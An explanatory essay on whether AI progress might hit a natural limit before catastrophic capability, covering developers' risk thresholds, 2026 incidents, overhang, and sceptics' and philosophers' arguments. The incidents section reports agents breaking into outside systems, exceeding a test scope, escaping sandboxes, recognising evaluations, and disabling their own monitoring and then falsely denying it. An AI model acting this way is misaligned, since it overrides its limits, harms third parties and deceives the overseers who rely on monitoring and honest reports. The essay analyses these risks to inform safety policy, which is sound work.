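- AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

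At a doubled pace, one year brings as much progress as two years would at the normal pace. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, their combined effect is a ninefold improvement a year, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold.

Anthropic has no separate level for cyber attack, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers it as a separate area, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels for each area. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones.

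In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automatically find and exploit software flaws that are useful to attackers. It reaches Critical if it can do this against many of the best-protected systems without human help. In AI research, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical if it can fully automate the research. OpenAI set no levels for loss of human control, but said it was still developing evaluations for some of the relevant abilities, such as undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests.

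### What happens when a model reaches a level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with High capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, the requirements for High differ by area. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI has to guard against theft of the model and misuse by users. In cybersecurity, it probably also has to guard against the model misbehaving when staff use it widely. For AI research, it only has to guard against theft. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need.

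If a model could help amateurs make known weapons, Anthropic adds filters that block dangerous requests, gives vetted users special access, and strengthens security. If a model could help develop new weapons, Anthropic would extend these protections to more uses and share the most likely threats with policymakers. If a model reaches the level for AI research, the company is committed to logging all its critical development work and having AI search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.

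None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The levels therefore serve as warnings, and a company can cross one and keep scaling.

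### Why loss and compute don't reveal the level

Nobody can say at what loss or training compute a model will reach any of these levels. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but differed greatly in ability. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are far better at hacking than GPT-4.5, although by most estimates they took less compute to train.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a level.

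Deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities requires judgement even after it has been tested. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, cannot yet replace the rare experts in weapons development. But he complains that the company hasn't explained what higher score would have changed its conclusion. Without such a score, nobody can work out how much further scaling could go before a plateau would come too late to prevent dangerous capabilities.

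### Levels that models have reached

The companies' own assessments give the best public picture of where models stand.

| Level | Status |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: known biological and chemical weapons | Reached, with stronger protections since May 2025 |
| OpenAI: High in biology and chemistry | OpenAI has applied the safeguards since July 2025 |
| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | OpenAI has applied the safeguards since February 2026 |
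| OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity | Reached, as OpenAI announced in September 2026 |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Met in November 2026, based on expected future models |
| Anthropic: new biological and chemical weapons | Not reached by November 2026 |

Both companies first applied their biology safeguards as a precaution, because they couldn't rule out that a model had reached the level. The same happened in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI still planned a broad release, but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted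 testers.

By OpenAI's definition, a model that opens unprecedented routes to severe harm in cybersecurity already exists, so a plateau starting today would come too late to prevent one. But companies set their thresholds early to leave time for safeguards, and a model above a threshold might still be unable to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's announcement about AI research is harder to interpret. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November stock-market filing in which the company declared the level met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the level, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Anthropic had also admitted in an earlier filing that it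 noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But it hasn't published the forecasts behind its decision, and they would be wrong if progress plateaued.

The most striking recent evidence comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that help keep internet traffic secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. They don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The Record (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid.

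The companies did not name any algorithms, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they are restricting access to the research. Still, if two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, a third may do so too. If AI progress stopped, the discoveries and the models that made them would still exist.

### Models that acted outside their instructions

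A model can also do harm when nobody wants it to. In several incidents in 2026, models broke into real computer systems or bypassed their developers' controls.

In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later concluded it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune. In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described its direct effects as minor.

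ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, describes two other cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents may just have been too persistent, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic had similar problems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the cases. After discovering the fourth, it searched about 481 million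 and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw worse behaviour in its own hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the public version's safeguards.

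Milder cases also occurred in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the milder cases to be minimal.

These incidents fell far short of catastrophe, but they make it less plausible that models will stay under reliable control until they are much more capable than today's. Even if capability stopped growing, companies would still have to find and fix the same faults in millions of agents at work.

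### The case that today's models are not yet catastrophic

Anthropic rates the risk of dangerous behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. The rating was "very low" until August. In the system card for its 5.1 models, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents.

The newest model, Mythos 5.2, also behaved much better in one test. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Some of this improvement could be due to the model recognising the test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming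 harder to monitor* that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

In biology, AI models can help experts but are still far from replacing them. Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems, and Mowshowitz quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. But no team's report, with this model or earlier ones, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but it often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

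Figures on software flaws come closest to measuring actual harm. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number recorded had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If AI had helped attackers more than defenders, we might expect that share to have risen.

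The steady 1.4% share offers limited reassurance, because the total number of flaws has more than doubled to 100,000. The number exploited has therefore roughly doubled too, from under 700 to 1,400. Neither the share nor the count measures damage, since one flaw in a hospital's network can matter more than a hundred in obscure software.

All this supports the more general argument that a dangerous ability does not cause harm by itself. To turn a model's ability into a catastrophe, someone has to want to cause one, get the model to cooperate despite its safeguards, carry out the steps the model can't do, and get past the people defending the target. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern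 AI.

The argument is sound, but much of it relies on safeguards and defences. It is a good reason to think that today's models will not cause a catastrophe, and an equally good reason to keep improving those safeguards.

Defenders may also have little time. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories expected AI to make sophisticated hacking cheaper and easier to obtain. Some signatories sell security products and so have an interest in the warning, but others develop the models that create the problem.

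The evidence suggests that the answer depends on the danger. If AI progress stopped now, AI would already have passed at least one developer's highest warning threshold for hacking. But a plateau could still come before AI can replace the rare experts in weapons development or permanently escape human control.

### What would still change after a stop

Even if no developer ever trained a model better than today's best, what people can do with AI would still grow for several years.

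#### Cheaper access

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a price of $40 per million output tokens, lower than for the previous versions, and response speeds up to 30% faster. Better chips alone would keep reducing the cost after scaling stopped. If prices fell in line with the current 49% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, a million output tokens would cost about $12 after three years. More people could then afford to run a model on thousands of targets, or let it try the same difficult task many times.

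#### Better tools and prompting

A better harness or prompt, such as one that has the model check its work, improves a model's performance. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the techniques improved performance on the relevant benchmark by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Teams in Anthropic's biology exercise also had operational problems that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from a lack of ability in Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could fix these problems without training a new model.

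#### Further training of existing models

Developers could keep applying reinforcement learning to existing base models, as they did when OpenAI's pretraining stalled. They could also train a model further on a narrow subject. Davidson and colleagues found that this kind of extra training typically costs less than 1% as much as the original run, so many more groups can afford it. A strict stop would have to cover this work too, which would be much harder to notice than a giant pretraining run. Automated research could also produce better methods.

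#### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

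If open developers kept up their pace, they would match today's best public models overall by about March 2027, and in hacking by about that summer. They might take longer, because benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability and the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. But the models they were trying to match would no longer be improving.

A company that sells access to a model can block dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. It can't do either once people have downloaded the model, and they can retrain it to remove its safeguards. While the best closed models keep improving, the companies that run them can give defenders abilities that attackers won't find in an open model for several months. OpenAI's early access for trusted testers depends on this lead. A stop at the frontier would let open models catch up, so defenders would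 have to finish preparing before that happens.

### Chips that pile up during a plateau

A long plateau could also make the next breakthrough more abrupt. Suppose progress stops because researchers run out of good methods, while companies keep buying chips to serve customers. When someone finds a better method, developers can immediately apply it on far more hardware than they had when progress stopped. Researchers call this a hardware overhang.

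The size of the effect depends on spending. If the industry's stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year through a five-year plateau, it would end up about 98 times as large. Training compute for leading models grew about fivefold a year before 2026, so developers would have nearly three years' worth of that growth available immediately. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, roughly what better chips provide in the long run at constant spending, it would end up 7.6 times as large, and developers would have about 15 months' worth. They could also run many more copies of the resulting model.

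If progress were steady, developers would train several models of intermediate size and have time to test each one. After a long plateau, they could skip those steps, and a dangerous ability might appear in the first large model to use a new method.

Chess shows that hardware can be good enough long before the methods are. In 1997, beating the world champion took an IBM supercomputer, Deep Blue. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by a writer known as hippke, estimates that a modern chess program would have played as well on a desktop computer from 1994.

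The chips would accumulate only if the plateau came from a lack of methods or data, rather than a shortage of chips, electricity or money. Even then, investors would probably lose interest and companies would buy fewer chips. Old chips also fail or become too costly to run, and customers would be using many of the rest.

New methods also tend to start small. OpenAI's first reasoning models are a good test, because developers already had far more computing power than they were using for reinforcement learning. When they scaled reinforcement learning up, progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed, but there was no single enormous jump, because they needed time to build training tasks and learn to use the method at scale. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for catch-up growth after pauses in other technologies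 and found no clear case.

These objections make a sudden jump less likely, but capabilities could still rise faster than people would expect after five quiet years. The danger would be greatest if governments and companies had dismissed their safety staff during those years.

### What a stop would improve

A stop would still make the world safer, mainly because catastrophes that require abilities beyond today's models would remain out of reach while it lasted. For instance, someone planning a new biological weapon would still have to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists in the field if models couldn't replace them.

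It would also give defenders time to fix flaws that AI has already found. In Anthropic's public ledger of such flaws, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). These maintainers often work in small teams or as volunteers, and a stronger model every few weeks adds to the flaws they have to fix.

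Replacing weak cryptography takes even longer. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their move to post-quantum cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They have money and skilled staff, but a small hospital or water company may have old equipment that it can't easily update. If AI got no better at finding mathematical weaknesses, such organisations would have a better chance of replacing their cryptography before an attacker exploited one.

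Safety researchers would benefit too. Studying why a model misbehaves takes months, but the best model usually leads for only weeks, so their findings are often about a model that companies are already replacing. With a fixed set of models, they could repeat each other's experiments, develop tests that models can't recognise as tests, and follow up on cases such as the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring. Some of what they learned might not apply to a later, more capable kind of AI, but the basic work on monitoring and security probably would.

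Developers already find much shorter delays worthwhile. Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei, who made both decisions, still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it would give up AI's benefits, such as better treatments for disease. A natural plateau would also mean giving up those benefits, and at the start of one, a company would not know whether it had six weeks or ten years to prepare.

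## Arguments that a natural limit will keep humanity safe

Several well-known researchers expect something to hold AI back, but they disagree about what. Some think today's models lack an ability that scaling can't give them. Others think the field has run short of ideas, or that the world will adopt AI too slowly for it to do sudden harm. Few of them conclude that safety measures are unnecessary.

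### An ability that scale does not supply

Gary Marcus's argument has three premises:

1. Scaling laws may stop holding, and they don't measure comprehension, as he argued in 2022.
2. Larger models still have the old faults, such as making up facts.
3. Reasoning models improved mostly at mathematics and programming, and the same methods are unlikely to work as well in the open-ended real world.

Marcus concludes that reliable general intelligence needs new ideas, even if scaling is part of the solution. As evidence, he cites Grok 3, which xAI trained with 15 times the compute of its predecessor. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) reports that Grok 3 generated an account of an earthquake in Montana that never happened and couldn't label the parts of a bicycle.

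Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, publicly mocked Marcus's "wall" essay in 2022. But like Marcus, he thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He wants to replace them with systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of their actions. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. By that estimate, the child has learned how objects move and fall, before being able to read, from roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

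LeCun has also argued that long answers must fail. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error that the answer can't recover from, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts.

This second argument has failed because reasoning models routinely write answers of that length and often get them right. They can correct mistakes along the way, so few errors are irrecoverable. The argument from sensory data is still open, though breaking into a computer network doesn't require learning how objects fall.

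### An age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the age of scaling, now thinks it is over. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI had an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. Now that computers are so big, he doubts that another hundredfold increase would transform AI, and he thinks the field needs ideas again.

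Sutskever's main reason is that models are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

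Many people took this as a prediction of a plateau, but Sutskever corrected them within days. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he said scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

Computer scientist Sara Hooker reaches a similar view from different evidence. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, because small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, notes that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. Part of Llama's advantage came from more text, since Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Even so, by the usual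 rule of thumb, training Llama took only about a fifth of the compute.

Hooker's evidence is a good reason not to judge a model by its size, but it weakens the case for a natural limit. If developers can get better results from a fifth of the compute, a shortage of chips or electricity will hold them back less.

A shortage of ideas could also end suddenly. Sutskever points out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, was trained on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. A small group could therefore find the missing idea without building a giant data centre that outsiders would notice.

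He is trying to do this himself at his company, Safe Superintelligence. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion in the company in July 2026, eight months after the interview. The company's compute should grow about tenfold, and Sutskever announced that it now had research worth scaling. He thinks he may have found what he said was missing, which matters to anyone who relies on his diagnosis, but outsiders can't check this because the company keeps its work secret.

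### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for calm without assuming that capability will stop growing. With Benedikt Ströbl, they wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024) that it was "premature" to declare the death of model scaling. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* bases the case for calm on what happens after a model exists.

In one such argument, researchers improve methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organizations slowly learn to use the products. The last steps can take decades. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their factories around the new power source. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, regulation and ordinary caution slow adoption further.

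They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. Power depends on money, legal permission, physical equipment and other people's cooperation, which an intelligent system doesn't get automatically. Other people will also have AI and can use it to defend themselves.

This is a strong argument against the idea that a better model would transform the economy overnight. Anthropic's experience fits it, since staff felt about 12 times faster at their work while the overall pace of progress only about doubled.

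The argument from slow adoption is much weaker for attacks. A hospital must adopt an AI system to benefit from it, but an attacker can use one against the hospital without its permission. An OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's Medicare portal even though the government had not adopted the agent. Defenders can adopt AI too, as Narayanan and Kapoor would reply, but their own account of slow adoption suggests that many will do so late.

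### S-curves

Another argument draws on the history of technology. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, has long argued that exponential trends are the early parts of S-curves, because nothing can grow exponentially forever. By this reasoning, AI capability, which has grown exponentially on some measures, should level off too.

Passenger aircraft are a good precedent for a technology levelling off. Most airliners have cruised at about 900 kilometres an hour since the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was so expensive to run that it never had a successor. Cost has held speeds down for more than 60 years, even though engineers knew how to build faster airliners. But aircraft had already destroyed whole cities before their speed levelled off, so this plateau came too late to prevent the worst harm.

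The simplest S-curve is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and m is the date when y reaches half the ceiling. At any moment, y is growing at a rate of k(1 − y/L). When y is a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still 90% as fast as at the beginning, so the early part of the curve reveals very little about where it will end. Suppose time horizons double every four months. An S-curve with a ceiling ten times higher and a midpoint 13 months later would have almost the same early values.

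The formula can also give a rough lower bound for the ceiling. If growth has slowed by less than 10%, the ceiling must be at least ten times the present level. For a 12-hour time horizon, that is at least 120 hours, or three working weeks. The measured growth in time horizons has sped up since 2024, which a single S-curve can't explain.

AI progress looks more like a series of S-curves than a single one. At OpenAI, for example, reinforcement learning took over when pretraining stalled. The S-curve argument correctly predicts that each method will stop producing gains. But to predict when capability will stop growing, a forecaster would have to know which method will be the last.

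### What the sceptics conclude about safety

Marcus's 2025 essay is about investment and draws no conclusion about safety measures. Elsewhere he has called for more of them, and he regards unreliable models as a reason for regulation. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and in May he told the US Senate that AI needed independent oversight.

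Sutskever told Patel that capping the power of the most powerful AI would be "materially helpful", though he wasn't sure how to do it. He also predicted that AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety once their systems started to seem powerful.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticizes rules that apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. She argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and that such rules could therefore miss a small but dangerous model. She recommends designing better rules.

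Narayanan and Kapoor do reject some safety measures, especially attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few developers. They instead recommend resilience, a safety plan in which society does a lot of work to strengthen its defences and its ability to recover from harm.

LeCun comes closest to the view that safety measures can wait. In 2024 he called the idea that AI is an existential threat "complete B.S." and wrote that the field needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control systems much smarter than people. He still wants designers to build guardrails into future systems. His claim that it is too early to work on controlling superintelligence doesn't imply that nobody needs to secure existing systems.

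### The predictions against the results of 2026

In a March 2025 interview, LeCun predicted that using language models would come to feel like having someone with a PhD beside you, but that the models would be systems with a gigantic memory, unable to invent solutions to new problems. Mathematics is a good test of this prediction because nobody can look up the answer to an open problem, and people can check a proposed solution.

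The prediction failed within about a year and a half. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that dates from 1859, followed in November and was also found with AI. That month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

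LeCun and Marcus could reply that these systems are more than language models, since they use reinforcement learning, long reasoning and sometimes programs that check proofs. That reply would support a claim about the limits of pretraining alone, but not a limit on capability, because developers are free to combine methods. In a declaration, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, offer a better defence. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but consider this only a proxy for understanding, which they see as the real goal of mathematics.

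Hong's November study of real work gives the sceptics much stronger support. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. When staff graded the results by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's capability index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

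We would expect these faults from Sutskever's comparison of the two students. A model may have had an enormous amount of practice at problems with checkable answers, but much less at deciding which result matters. The study covers only one organization's work, and an average of 82% is far from useless, but the findings are still good evidence that models lack something ordinary professionals have.

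Both sets of results can be true. The sceptics were right that models would stay uneven and unreliable, but those who thought this would keep models from doing original work at the highest level were wrong. Unevenness is little protection against catastrophe, since the unreleased models that found weaknesses in widely used cryptography didn't need to be good at writing research reports to do so.

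### The technical plateau in "AI Survival Stories"

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have given the most careful analysis of a natural limit as a way to survive. Their paper starts from a two-premise argument for doom:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their future. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. The first premise fails if the science is too difficult (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The second fails if powerful systems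 have no goals that lead them to destroy us (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable the ones that do (oversight).

One argument for a technical plateau is that superintelligence may not be a coherent idea. Intelligence consists of many abilities, such as memory, planning and creativity, and these may not add up to one quantity that can keep rising. The paper gives three challenges to a technical plateau:

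- AI that is about as capable as people could improve AI, and each improvement could speed up the next.
- Superintelligence may be unnecessary for a catastrophe. Millions of human-level systems that run much of the economy and many weapons could be enough.
- The record of scaling, together with the money and talent going into AI, suggests that human-level systems will arrive soon.

The second challenge is the most convincing, because it holds even if superintelligence is impossible. The first depends on whether automated research can sustain itself, which Naam and others dispute. The third relies on older evidence about scaling, and the paper acknowledges that planning may need a new architecture or that human text may run out. It replies that such obstacles matter more over the next few decades than over millennia.

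#### The probability

Cappelen and colleagues use imaginary people with different opinions to show how to combine the four chances, but they never say how likely they themselves think a technical plateau is. Each figure below is the chance that a story comes true if the stories to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
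| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The last column shows the chance that all four stories fail. For the alignment fan, it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The paper calls the strong optimist's view inappropriate given the challenges to each story, and argues that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two kinds of plateau an 80% chance between them still has to give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%.

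By the same method, if the other three stories each have a 50% chance, raising the chance of a technical plateau from 10% to 90% lowers the risk of destroying humanity from about 11% to 1.25%. Even the lower figure is far higher than anyone would accept from a power station.

### Why the barrier must hold for centuries

The paper is about whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and it is much harder to believe that a technical plateau would last that long. If there were a 1% chance in each decade that somebody found a way past it, the plateau would have a 97% chance of lasting 30 years, but only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 5% chance of lasting 3,000. For a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years, the chance of somebody getting past it in any year could be no more than about 1 in 28,000, and there are only about 70 years of AI research from which to judge that.

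Research couldn't in this way erode a barrier set by the laws of physics. But physics clearly allows human-level intelligence, since the human brain achieves it on about 20 watts. Sutskever similarly treats people's ability to learn as proof that a machine could do it, though he adds that neurons may do more computing than we think. If millions of human-level systems would be enough for a catastrophe, the barrier has to be a lack of knowledge or engineering skill, and researchers tend to overcome such barriers eventually.

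Someone who cares mainly about the next 30 years can reasonably settle for a plateau that lasts that long. It would give people time to make progress on alignment and oversight, which humanity would have to depend on once the plateau ended, unless it had agreed on a ban.

The long time horizon also counts against the other stories. Cappelen and colleagues argue that even under oversight, small risks would add up over time, and that no past accident has held back a technology for a thousand years. So their argument doesn't show that a technical plateau is less likely to last than a ban.

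### The published commentaries

In a reply to the paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, distinguishes decisive risks, such as a nuclear war, from risks that accumulate. Banks, for example, may run down their reserves for years without visible trouble, until a shock they could once have absorbed causes a financial crisis. Widespread use of fairly weak AI in politics, business and the military could make society fragile in the same way. A technical plateau wouldn't prevent this, because the harm would come from how widely people use AI.

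Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that if weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, this would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems would have been powerful enough to cause it. This reply keeps their argument consistent but makes a technical plateau less likely, because capability would have to stop below the level at which AI could slowly ruin institutions. Nobody knows whether today's systems are already above that level.

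Leonard Dung, another philosopher, objected that the four stories may not be the only ones, so multiplying their chances of failure gives an upper bound on the risk. Dung's example is a world in which aligned AI systems hold back dangerous ones. The three philosophers accept the point but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much, because they think their list covers most plausible ways to survive. The list arguably also omits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If the world limits what even a very capable system can do, humanity could survive without a plateau, perfect alignment or perfect oversight.

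In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that the paper's case against alignment is weak, but does not address the technical plateau. For example, nation states have conflicting goals and seek power, but that alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. If Svarc is right, the overall risk is lower than the paper suggests, and humanity needs a technical plateau less.

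## Relying on a limit compared with preparing for continued progress

None of these arguments settles how likely a natural limit is, but governments, companies and funders still have to decide how much to spend on safety. A short calculation shows how confident in a limit they would need to be to justify skipping safety work.

Let p be the chance that a limit holds below the dangerous level. L is the loss to expect if dangerous AI arrives and nobody has prepared, r is the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and c is what preparation costs. Preparation pays off if the limit fails, which has a chance of 1 − p, so it is worth its cost when

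c < (1 − p) × r × L

Suppose someone is 80% confident in a limit and thinks preparation would prevent a tenth of the loss, L. Preparing is then worth up to 0.2 × 0.1 × L, or 2% of L. These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows the highest worthwhile cost of preparing, as a share of L, for other values.

| Confidence in a limit (p) | r = 1% | r = 10% | r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 15% |
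| 80% | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a $300 billion loss were certain without preparation, preparation would be worth up to 2% of that, or roughly $6 billion. If the loss had only a one-in-ten chance, the expected loss L would be $30 billion and preparation would be worth up to roughly $600 million.

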